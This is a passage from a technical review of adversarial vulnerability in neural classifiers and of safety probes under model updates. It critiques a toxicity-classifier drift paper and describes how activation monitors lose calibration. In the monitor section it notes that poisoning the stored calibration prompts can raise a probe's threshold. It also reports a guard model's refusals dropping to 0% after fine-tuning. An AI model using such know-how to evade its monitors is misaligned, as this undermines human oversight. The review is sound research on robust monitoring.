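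This may overstate what the low accuracy shows. The term for the ten other networks adds evidence for the correct class, which the training labels then pair with the wrong class. The alterations may therefore have misled the new classifier rather than just giving it nothing to learn from. The main conclusion doesn't depend on this, because an attack that fools one network while the others become more confident of the right answer must exploit something specific to that network.

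Nakkiran also built a dataset on which such flaws appear without any fragile features. Its images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on a scale from −1 to 1. He trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its prediction on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. In this case the vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels, though few real datasets are so simple.

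Engstrom and colleagues accept that attacks can exploit flaws of this kind and say they never meant to rule this out. They claim that fixing the flaws would not remove the vulnerability that comes from useful features. They also think Nakkiran's result supports their account of transfer. Ilyas and colleagues had trained five architectures on their relabelled images, and the architectures that learned more from the images were also easier to fool with attacks made for the original network. Nakkiran's attacks fit this trend, since they don't transfer to other networks and networks don't learn from images made with them.

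Researchers can use linear probes for a small test between the two accounts. In one exploratory experiment, researchers attacked a CLIP-based classifier of fruit and vegetables while using probes to track simple concepts in its layers. As the attack changed the classifier's label for a lemon to "tomato", the probe for "ovaloid" faded in the last layer and the probe for "sphere" became active. The sphere probe did not change in the first layer or a middle one. When the target was a banana, which is yellow like the lemon, the probe for "yellow" stayed the same throughout.

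This is roughly the result we would expect if attacks work by adding features of the target class. But activations in the last layer largely reflect the label the network is about to give, so almost any successful attack might make them look more like a tomato's. The features account also concerns patterns that people can't see, and roundness is visible. Running the same probes during an attack like Nakkiran's would be more informative. If "sphere" became active there too, the probes could not distinguish the two kinds of attack.

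### Vulnerability as a consequence of errors in noise

Ford and colleagues argue that, given how often classifiers err in random noise, nobody should be surprised that attackers find errors nearby. Their flat-boundary calculation is only an approximation for real networks, but they also use a theorem that holds for every classifier. If noise of standard deviation σ causes errors at a rate μ below one half, then at least half of the noisy images lie within a distance of

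−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

of an error, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, this distance is about 0.23, as in the flat-boundary calculation. The theorem is about noisy images, however, so whether clean images are equally close to an error remains a matter for measurement.

Ford and colleagues also found that networks trained on noisy images became harder to attack, and that networks trained on attacked images made fewer errors on noisy ones. Each method worked best against the kind of change used in training. Defences that only masked gradients did not improve accuracy on noisy images, so testing on such images is also an easy way to detect these defences.

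The link has exceptions. One network for handwritten digits, trained on attacked images, resisted small attacks better but did no better on noisy images. The link also doesn't extend to every corruption. Training an ImageNet network on noisy images raised its average accuracy on a set of corruptions from 45.0% to 52.6%, but lowered its accuracy on foggy images from 60.0% to 54.0%. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on attacked images was 55.3% accurate under the most severe contrast change, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary network.

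These experiments can't establish that errors on noisy inputs make a network vulnerable, since both kinds of training also change its features and margins. They also don't explain why the network makes errors on noisy inputs at all. Engstrom and colleagues point out that useful but fragile features could also cause these errors, in which case the noise account and the features account would describe the same vulnerability at different levels.

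### More features than dimensions

Superposition concerns the representation itself, whereas the explanations so far concern the data or the boundary between classes. A network uses superposition when it represents more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature partly activates others.

Suppose a classifier has five classes but an embedding of only two numbers. It represents evidence for the classes as five arrows of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart, and scores each class by how far the embedding extends along its arrow. An input with one unit of evidence for class 1 only scores 1 for that class, cos 72° ≈ 0.31 for the neighbouring classes 2 and 5, and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 for the other two. The margin between the top two scores is about 0.69. With five dimensions, the arrows could all be at right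 angles, and the margin would be 1.

If evidence can be negative, the shortest change that ties the scores of classes 1 and 2 has a length of 0.37. It lowers the evidence for class 1 by 0.14 and raises the evidence for class 2 by the same amount. Most of the change is to other classes, raising the evidence for class 3 by 0.22 and lowering it for class 5 by 0.22. Class 1 still has by far the most evidence, so pushing any further produces a genuine error. With five dimensions, the shortest change has a length of 0.71 and ties the scores only by making the evidence for the two classes equal, so pushing further would change the correct label too.

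In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. Vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension.

### Removing superposition in a toy classifier

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this idea in linear classifiers much like the example. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. The network must pass this evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. Because the labelling rule is known, the researchers could recompute the correct label after each attack and count only genuine errors.

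They derived the most damaging direction from the network's weights. PGD attacks closely matched it, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. This is weak evidence that superposition causes the errors, because in a linear network PGD should find the steepest direction whether or not the features overlap. A 2026 replication found that attacks match the predicted direction even with one dimension per class, although those attacks fail to change the label. It also found that in the smallest network, random perturbations that did change the label had a similarity of 0.64 to the predicted direction, so part of the match comes from selecting successful attacks.

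Varying the number of classes per dimension gives much better evidence. The table shows accuracy under attack in the original experiment and the replication:

| Classes per dimension | Original, 2 dimensions | Replication, 2 dimensions | Original, 5 dimensions | Replication, 5 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
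| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

Within each column, the number of classes rises along with superposition, and more classes mean more wrong answers the network could give. Comparing columns largely removes this problem. In the replication, accuracy was 97.3% for five classes in five dimensions but 79.5% for four classes in two. Some of the replication's figures differ from the original paper's because it used longer training and a stronger attack, which the paper describes but its released code omits.

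Stevinson and colleagues also propose that attacks transfer between networks that arrange classes similarly. When the evidence for different classes was independent, networks trained from different random starts arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred between them. When neighbouring classes tended to occur together, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way, and 98% transferred. The replication confirmed the trend but not every detail of the arrangement. Stevinson and colleagues expected features that occur together to avoid interfering with each other, but in the replication such features collapsed onto a shared direction when dimensions were scarce.

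So superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable in this setting. Stevinson and colleagues don't claim that it is necessary, and the faint stripe example shows that it isn't. A classifier that uses only that stripe has one feature and one dimension, so it has no superposition, but a tiny change to the input still reverses its label.

### The same idea in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the readout. For every class except the original and target, they correlated how far each attack pushed towards that class with how much the class's readout weights overlapped with the attack's direction. On CIFAR-10, the average correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Without a narrow layer, strong weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, reduced the effective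 number of dimensions from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

The high correlations are partly a result of arithmetic. If two classes have similar readout weights, any shift that raises one logit also tends to raise the other, and two dimensions leave few other directions for a shift. The correlation therefore shows that attacks follow the geometry of the readout, but not that the overlap makes the network easier to attack. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Arora et al. (2026), reports that adversarial robustness stayed low and roughly flat as the narrow layer shrank. If interference were the main cause of vulnerability in these networks, shrinking the layer should make them more vulnerable, unless robustness was already too low to fall much further.

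*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) makes the stronger claim that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis tested this in both directions in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. They first varied how often each feature was present, because networks use more superposition when features are rare. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, but dipped when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Making features rarer also changes the inputs, although they argue that this should have worked against the trend.

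In a second experiment, which kept the frequency of the features fixed, training the networks on attacked inputs made them more robust and reduced superposition. The robust networks often resisted attack better than expected from their remaining superposition, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

In ResNet-18, Gorton and Lewis could test whether robustness affects superposition but not the reverse, since nobody has a way to change superposition in a real network without changing anything else. They trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18s that had undergone different amounts of adversarial training. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can't think of another explanation. But robust training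 might make activations less varied, which could also make them easier to reconstruct. Arora et al. likewise say that untested confounds in this measure limit what it shows about the number of features and their interference.

Gorton and Lewis also found that PGD images activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features as clean images in the last stage of ResNet-18. This is consistent with attacks working through many interfering features, but FGSM images activated only 1.02 times as many. An autoencoder may also need more features to describe any unusual activation, whether or not interference caused it.

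### What adversarial training does to the features

The features account and the superposition account may be connected. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same kind of toy network but made 30 features strong and 70 weak, to stand for robust and non-robust features. Networks trained on attacked inputs dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested. Ordinary training dropped none at two of those levels. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training discards non-robust features, which leaves fewer to represent and so reduces superposition.

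If that is right, the fall in superposition after adversarial training could be a side effect of losing fragile features rather than the cause of the network's robustness. But the design made this result likely, because the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones and the attacks could change an input by about five times a weak feature's maximum value. The networks also reconstructed their inputs instead of classifying them. Elimadi acknowledges that the theory still needs testing in real networks.

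Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer and computed each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation. The effective number of features is then

F = exp( −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ ),

and dividing F by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition. Five equally active features in two neurons give F = 5 and a measure of 2.5.

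Across several architectures, including ResNet-18, adversarial training tended to increase the effective number of features when the task was simple and the network had ample capacity, and to reduce it when the task was hard or capacity was limited. Bereska and colleagues conclude that this contradicts the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability. It contradicts the simple version, in which a network can become more robust only by reducing superposition. But a network could represent more features and still arrange them so that they interfere less with the label. Gorton and Lewis's result needn't conflict with these findings, because ImageNet is a hard task for a network as small as ResNet-18.

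### Causal graphs of images and labels

Some papers on adversarial examples use "causal" to describe the process that generates the data. In *CausalAdv*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021) draw a graph in which an image's content and style both cause the image, but only the content causes the label. The attacker's perturbation depends on the image, the label and the network's weights.

In this graph, style and label are unrelated overall but become associated once the image is given. Suppose a photograph can look reddish either because it shows a tomato or because the photographer used a red filter. Even if filters and tomatoes are unrelated, reddish photographs taken without a filter are more likely to show tomatoes than those taken with one. A classifier can learn such associations between style and label, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial vulnerability originates from relying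 on them too heavily.

The conclusion depends on a graph drawn from general knowledge rather than inferred from data. The graph is based on the assumptions that content and style are independent and that a change too small for people to notice does not alter the content. Under these assumptions, it is unclear whether a faint pattern produced by real cat fur is content or style. It comes from the cat, which suggests content, but people don't use it to recognise cats, which suggests style.

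Zhang and colleagues' defence trains the classifier to treat the association between style and label the same way on clean and attacked images, and this improves robustness. They note that it closely resembles existing forms of adversarial training, which work without the graph, so its success is little evidence that the graph is correct. The graph also treats the network as a single set of weights, with no variable for a layer, a channel or a direction, so it can't show which of them carries an attack's effect to the label.

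### Instrumental variables

*Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network* (Kim, Lee and Ro, 2023) studies internal representations using instrumental variables, a method economists developed for when they can't run an experiment. For example, comparing the earnings of graduates and other people doesn't show how education affects earnings, because ability or family background may affect both education and earnings. David Card used distance to the nearest college as an instrument. Living near a college makes people more likely to attend, but presumably doesn't affect their earnings in any other way. The method works only if this assumption holds and the instrument is unrelated to the hidden causes of earnings.

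For a classifier, Kim and colleagues use the representation shift as the instrument and the attacked image's representation as the treatment. The outcome is a set of "causal features". To find these features, they train a second network to produce representations that lead to the correct label even under the worst changes a third network can find. They call the shift a reasonable instrument because, without the clean representation, it carries no relevant information about the prediction on the attacked image.

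That argument supports the assumption but doesn't test it, and there is good reason to doubt the assumption. An attacker computes the perturbation from the image, the label and the network in order to change the prediction, so whatever makes an image fragile can affect both the shift and the error. In Card's example, this would be like choosing college sites according to the earning power of the people nearby. The shift is also part of the treatment by definition, since the attacked representation is the clean one plus the shift.

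The features the method finds may still be useful for defence, because Kim and colleagues trained them to support correct labels. But many changes to a representation could produce the correct label, so finding one doesn't show what the network computed when it erred. Researchers use instrumental variables when they can't run an experiment, but in a network they can run one by patching the activations.

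## A worked audit of a toxicity classifier under embedding drift

An investigator can also alter the embeddings directly instead of perturbing the input. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues did this in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, a March 2026 workshop paper, to test whether a toxicity classifier would keep working after developers updated the language model that supplies its embeddings. They report that about one degree of such "embedding drift" reduces the classifier's performance to chance. If that were generally true, every model update would break the filters that depend on the model.

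### The experiment

Sahoo and colleagues used 10,000 comments, half of them toxic. They used a small Qwen language model to turn each comment into an embedding of 896 numbers, and scaled each embedding to length 1. They then standardised each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and trained a logistic regression on 7,000 of the comments.

The researchers simulated model updates rather than using an updated model. They altered the embeddings of the test comments, scaled them back to length 1 and gave them to the unchanged classifier. They used three kinds of alteration, each with an adjustable strength s: adding independent random noise with standard deviation s to every coordinate, adding the same vector of length s to every embedding, or mixing each embedding with a randomly rotated copy of itself.

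They report that at s = 0.02, the AUROC fell from about 0.85 to 0.50. The classifier's average confidence dropped by only 14%, and 72% of its errors had a confidence of at least 0.8. They call these failures silent because someone monitoring only confidence would hardly notice them.

According to the published schedule, 0.02 is also about the smallest nonzero strength they tested. Six evenly spaced values from 0 to 0.10 start with 0 and 0.02, and eight from 0 to 0.15 start with 0 and 0.021. The paper describes a sharp failure boundary at this point, but the schedule includes no measurements between no drift and collapse.

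The paper's code does not appear to be available, so the checks below are calculations from its formulas, not a rerun of the experiment. There also appears to be no published reply. The conference's listing repeats the figures without a correction, and *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a later study of real model updates, cites the result without disputing it.

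### One degree or thirty-one

Random noise of 0.02 per coordinate adds up to a length of about 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60 in 896 dimensions, more than half the embedding's length of 1. The noise is nearly at right angles to the embedding, so it turns the embedding by an angle whose tangent is about 0.60, or about 31 degrees. Scaling the result back to length 1 does not change the angle.

The same strength means something quite different in the other two conditions:

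| Alteration at s = 0.02 | Angle between old and new embedding |
|---|---|
| Independent noise in every coordinate | About 31° |
| The same vector added to every embedding | At most 1.1° |
| Mixing with a randomly rotated copy | About 1.8° |

"About one degree" therefore describes the fixed vector, not the noise. Noise that turned the embeddings by one degree would need a strength of about 0.0006, about 34 times smaller. The paper warns that adding drift before rescaling may not match real updates, but its abstract still gives the one-degree figure.

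### The signal-to-noise ratio

Sahoo and colleagues explain the collapse by comparing the classifier's score f with the noise that reaches it. If w is the vector of weights, the noise changes the score by a random amount with variance ‖w‖²s², so

signal-to-noise ratio = f² / (‖w‖²s²).

They assume that a typical score has magnitude 1 and that the weight vector has length √896, or about 30. The ratio is then 1 / (896 × 0.0004) ≈ 2.79. They say classification falls to chance below a ratio of about 3, but at 2.79 the noise has a standard deviation of 0.60 and would flip the sign of a score of 1 only about 5% of the time.

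The ratio can be turned into an AUROC by assuming that the scores of toxic and non-toxic comments follow normal distributions with equal spread. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, gives the formula

AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2),

where d′ is the distance between the two average scores divided by their spread, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

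1. An AUROC of 0.85 corresponds to d′ ≈ 1.47.
2. If the average squared score is 1, the two averages are about 0.59 and −0.59, and the spread is about 0.81.
3. The noise adds 1/2.79 ≈ 0.36 to the variance, which raises the spread to √(0.65 + 0.36) ≈ 1.00.
4. The new d′ is 1.18 / 1.00 = 1.18, which gives an AUROC of about 0.80.

Starting from 0.875 gives 0.82. The paper's own ratio therefore predicts a modest decline, not a collapse.

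### The missing division

The formula omits the step of dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. The researchers did this after adding the noise, so the division magnifies the noise as well. The squares of an embedding's 896 coordinates add up to 1, so the root-mean-square coordinate is 1/√896 ≈ 0.033, and the standard deviations can be no larger than this on average. Dividing by 0.033 makes the noise about 30 times as large, so its standard deviation in each standardised coordinate is 0.60.

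With weights of length 30, the noise in the score has a standard deviation of about 18, compared with a typical score of 1. The predicted AUROC is about 0.52, close to the reported 0.50. Noise of this size could therefore plausibly cause the collapse, though not for the reason the paper gives.

This prediction depends heavily on the length of the weights. If the standardised coordinates varied independently, weights of length 30 would produce scores of about 30, not 1. Both assumptions can hold only if the weights mostly follow directions in which the embeddings hardly vary. That can happen when coordinates are strongly correlated, but it needs checking. Here are the predicted values for several lengths, keeping the typical score at 1 and the starting AUROC at 0.85:

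| Length of the weights | Predicted AUROC, noise of 31° | Predicted AUROC, noise of 1° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| 30 | 0.52 | 0.81 |

Even with the longest weights, one degree of noise would leave most of the classifier's accuracy intact.

We can't determine the length of w from the paper, because its two descriptions of the training give very different limits. Its formula averages the loss over the comments and adds λ‖w‖², with λ = 1. Setting all the weights to zero gives a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and no penalty, so the best weights cannot have a penalty above 0.69, or a length above 0.83. But the paper also describes λ = 1 as the default in the scikit-learn software library. Scikit-learn sums the losses instead of averaging them, so by the same argument its default would allow a length of nearly 100 with 7,000 comments.

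The reported confidence is harder to reconcile with this. Sahoo and colleagues reason that noise flips the sign of a score without systematically reducing its size, but noise strong enough to bring the AUROC to 0.52 would greatly increase the size of most scores. Under the same assumptions, average confidence would rise from about 0.68 to above 0.95, and more than 90% of errors would have a confidence of at least 0.8. The paper reports that average confidence fell and that 72% of errors reached that level. Real scores needn't be normally distributed, but a fall in confidence where the calculation predicts a rise suggests that the experiment differed from its description.

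### The same vector for every comment

Adding a fixed vector v to every embedding provides a cleaner check, because it needs no assumption about the weights or the distribution of scores. Leaving out the standardisation, which doesn't affect the argument, the new score is

w · (z + sv) + b = (w · z + b) + s(w · v).

The last term is the same for every comment, so adding it cannot change their ranking or the AUROC. Scaling the embeddings back to length 1 can change the ranking slightly, but at s = 0.02 the scaling factors typically differ between comments by less than one part in a thousand.

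Sahoo and colleagues nevertheless report that the AUROC collapsed in this condition too. Mistakenly computing the AUROC from the predicted labels instead of the scores could produce such a result. If the shift pushes every score above zero, the classifier labels every comment toxic, and the labels no longer rank the comments. The paper's formula uses probabilities, so this is only a guess, but anyone with the code could test it in minutes.

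A shift that changes every score equally can still cause many errors at a fixed threshold. If harmless comments score around −1 and toxic ones around 1, adding 2 to every score preserves the ranking but makes the classifier flag nearly everything. Lowering the constant b by 2 would restore the original scores.

### Altered embeddings and updated models

The experiment is an intervention similar to a corrupting patch that uses artificial values. It can show that certain shifts in an embedding are sufficient to cause errors, if the code did what the paper describes. It doesn't show that typos, paraphrases or attacks produce those shifts, because the researchers altered no comments. It also doesn't show that updates produce them, and the paper lists the size of drift in real updates among its critical unknowns.

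Independent noise also imitates a model update poorly. It moves two copies of the same comment in different directions, whereas an updated model gives both copies the same new embedding and usually moves similar comments in similar ways. If an update has mostly rotated or shifted the embeddings, a classifier retrained on the new ones can recover the accuracy that the old one lost, but retraining can't recover information that independent noise has destroyed.

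### Measurements of real updates

Tsatsos trained linear probes on the activations of four language models to separate unsafe requests from safe ones with similar wording. He then applied them, unchanged, to later models built from the same four. Some were reasoning models made by distillation, in this case training on text written by a stronger model. In an earlier run with less complete records, he had also tried models trained further by reinforcement learning alone. His figures make a useful comparison with the artificial noise:

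| Change | Angle between old and new activations | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | About 1° or less | At most 0.002 |
| Distillation | 16° to 38° | −0.011 to +0.010 |
| Artificial noise (Sahoo and colleagues) | About 31° | About −0.35 |

The real drift of about one degree did almost no damage, and real drift comparable to the artificial noise did very little. The angle alone clearly doesn't determine the damage. Distillation had turned the direction between the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt by 30 to 35 degrees. If only that rotation mattered, the old probes would have kept 82 to 86% of the separation available in the new models. They kept 88 to 98%, probably because part of the rotation was in directions the probes ignore. The distillation angles come from the earlier run, and the models, prompts and probes differ from those of Sahoo and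 colleagues, so this is not a replication.

Other studies found larger losses. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that storing a model's weights at lower precision left most probes intact, while fine-tuning often made them unreliable. According to Shire and Kim, one common kind of fine-tuning changed AUROC by a median of −0.037, and retraining the probes recovered a median of 98% of the loss. They also cite average falls of 5.1 to 9.7 points for standard probes in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026). These losses are substantial but far smaller than the 35 points in the toxicity experiment, and the high recovery suggests that the updates mostly moved the signal instead of destroying it.

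AUROC can also stay nearly constant when a probe fails seriously. Shire and Kim set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model. In 18 comparisons, the AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. But when they replaced the base version of Mistral-7B with its instruction-tuned version, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. After another Mistral update, the probe's detection of harmful prompts fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. The effect is much like that of adding one vector to every embedding, except that the spread of the scores also changed. In 57 of 63 cases, the changes in the average and spread of the harmless prompts' scores accounted for the change in false alarms to within a factor of 1.5. The change in the average alone did so in 46.

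Choosing a new threshold from 1,000 stored harmless prompts returned the false-alarm rate to its target in all nine comparisons where Shire and Kim report the repair. This supports the explanation that the classifier's scores had shifted. The new threshold doesn't always restore the old detection rate, and someone who can add a few harmful prompts to the stored set can make the threshold far too high.

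Their fine-tuning experiment also separates the length of a shift from its direction. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B for 25 steps, either on general instructions or on data about safe behaviour. The average harmless prompt moved by 28.9 with the general data and 51.2 with the safety data, measured in units of each coordinate's standard deviation. The second shift was less than twice as long, but the cosine between the shift and the probe's direction was −0.0013 with the general data and 0.041 with the safety data. The distance moved along the probe's direction was therefore about 0.04 with the general data and 2.1 with the safety data, more than fifty times as far. In the worst layer, the false-alarm rate reached 1.6 times its target after the general training and 21 times after the safety training. They did only one training run with each kind of data, so another run may give different figures.

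An update can be much more destructive when it changes the classifier itself. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* fine-tuned language models dedicated to detecting harmful content, using only harmless data. The refusal rate of Granite Guardian, one of these models, fell from 85% to 0%. Sahoo and colleagues instead studied a classifier whose weights stay fixed while only its inputs shift.

### Base and instruction-tuned models

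Sahoo and colleagues also report that toxic and harmless comments were 20% less separable in an instruction-tuned model than in a base model. They suggest that instruction tuning makes the model represent borderline cases less distinctly. But their base model has 0.6 billion parameters and their instruction-tuned model has 4 billion, so size could also explain some or all of the difference.

The number of dimensions differs too. The paper gives 1,024 for the larger model, but *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) gives 2,560 for Qwen3-4B. With 2,560 dimensions, noise of strength 0.02 would be slightly longer than the embedding itself and turn it by about 45 degrees. Testing both models at the same noise strength would then expose the larger one to more drift.

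Studies that compared models of the same size suggest the opposite, though they used harmful requests instead of toxic comments. Tsatsos trained a new probe on the instruction-tuned version of each of his four models, and each probe's AUROC was 0.016 to 0.052 higher than that of the base model's probe. When Shire and Kim retrained probes after instruction tuning, the AUROC typically rose slightly. Neither study used the clustering measures from Sahoo and colleagues' appendix, so their results and that paper's could both be true. But the two studies give little support to the idea that instruction tuning generally makes harmful content harder to detect.

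### Experiments that would close the gaps

The easiest experiment is a rerun on the original embeddings. It should report the length of the weights, the standard deviation of each coordinate, and the noise that reaches the score. Testing strengths from 0.0006 to 0.02, which cover 1 to 31 degrees, would show where the decline begins. The fixed vector should come first, as a control. If it changes the AUROC noticeably, the code contains a mistake that someone needs to find before relying on the other results.

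To study updates, an investigator could run the same test comments through successive releases of one embedding model, all of the same size. The frozen classifier's AUROC and its error rates at the old threshold would show how much performance drops, and a classifier retrained on the new embeddings would show how much of that drop is recoverable. One testable claim might be that the average shift in the embeddings causes most of the new errors. The investigator would estimate that shift from a separate set of comments, subtract it from the new embeddings, and count how many labels return to what they were before the update. As a control, the investigator would subtract a random vector of the same length instead.

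If subtracting the average isn't enough, the next correction to try is a rotation. Alpman and Altun estimated rotations between entirely different language models from 600 unlabelled sentences. On several tasks that depend only on the input, the transferred probes kept 94 to 99.5% of the above-chance AUROC of probes trained on the new model. Applying the same method to two versions of one model would show how much of the drift a rotation can undo. Shire and Kim's results suggest measuring the false-alarm rate as well, because realigning the activations often left it well off its target even though the AUROC was fine.

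Measurements of drift need their own controls. When Shire and Kim ran identical weights on two types of processor, the activations differed slightly, but the false-alarm rate changed by less than 0.3%. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) points out that two estimates of the same direction differ because of sampling error alone. An investigator can measure that difference by splitting the comments in half and estimating the direction from each half in the same model.

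A claim about altered inputs needs a separate experiment with altered comments. Following the template for a testable claim, the investigator would misspell or rephrase toxic comments without changing their meaning, record the shifts in their embeddings, and return a feature chosen in advance to its clean value. The size of the shifts would also show whether a disturbance of 31 degrees occurs in practice. The obvious way to compare base and instruction-tuned models is to use pairs in which both models are the same size, drawn from several developers, and train a new classifier for each model.
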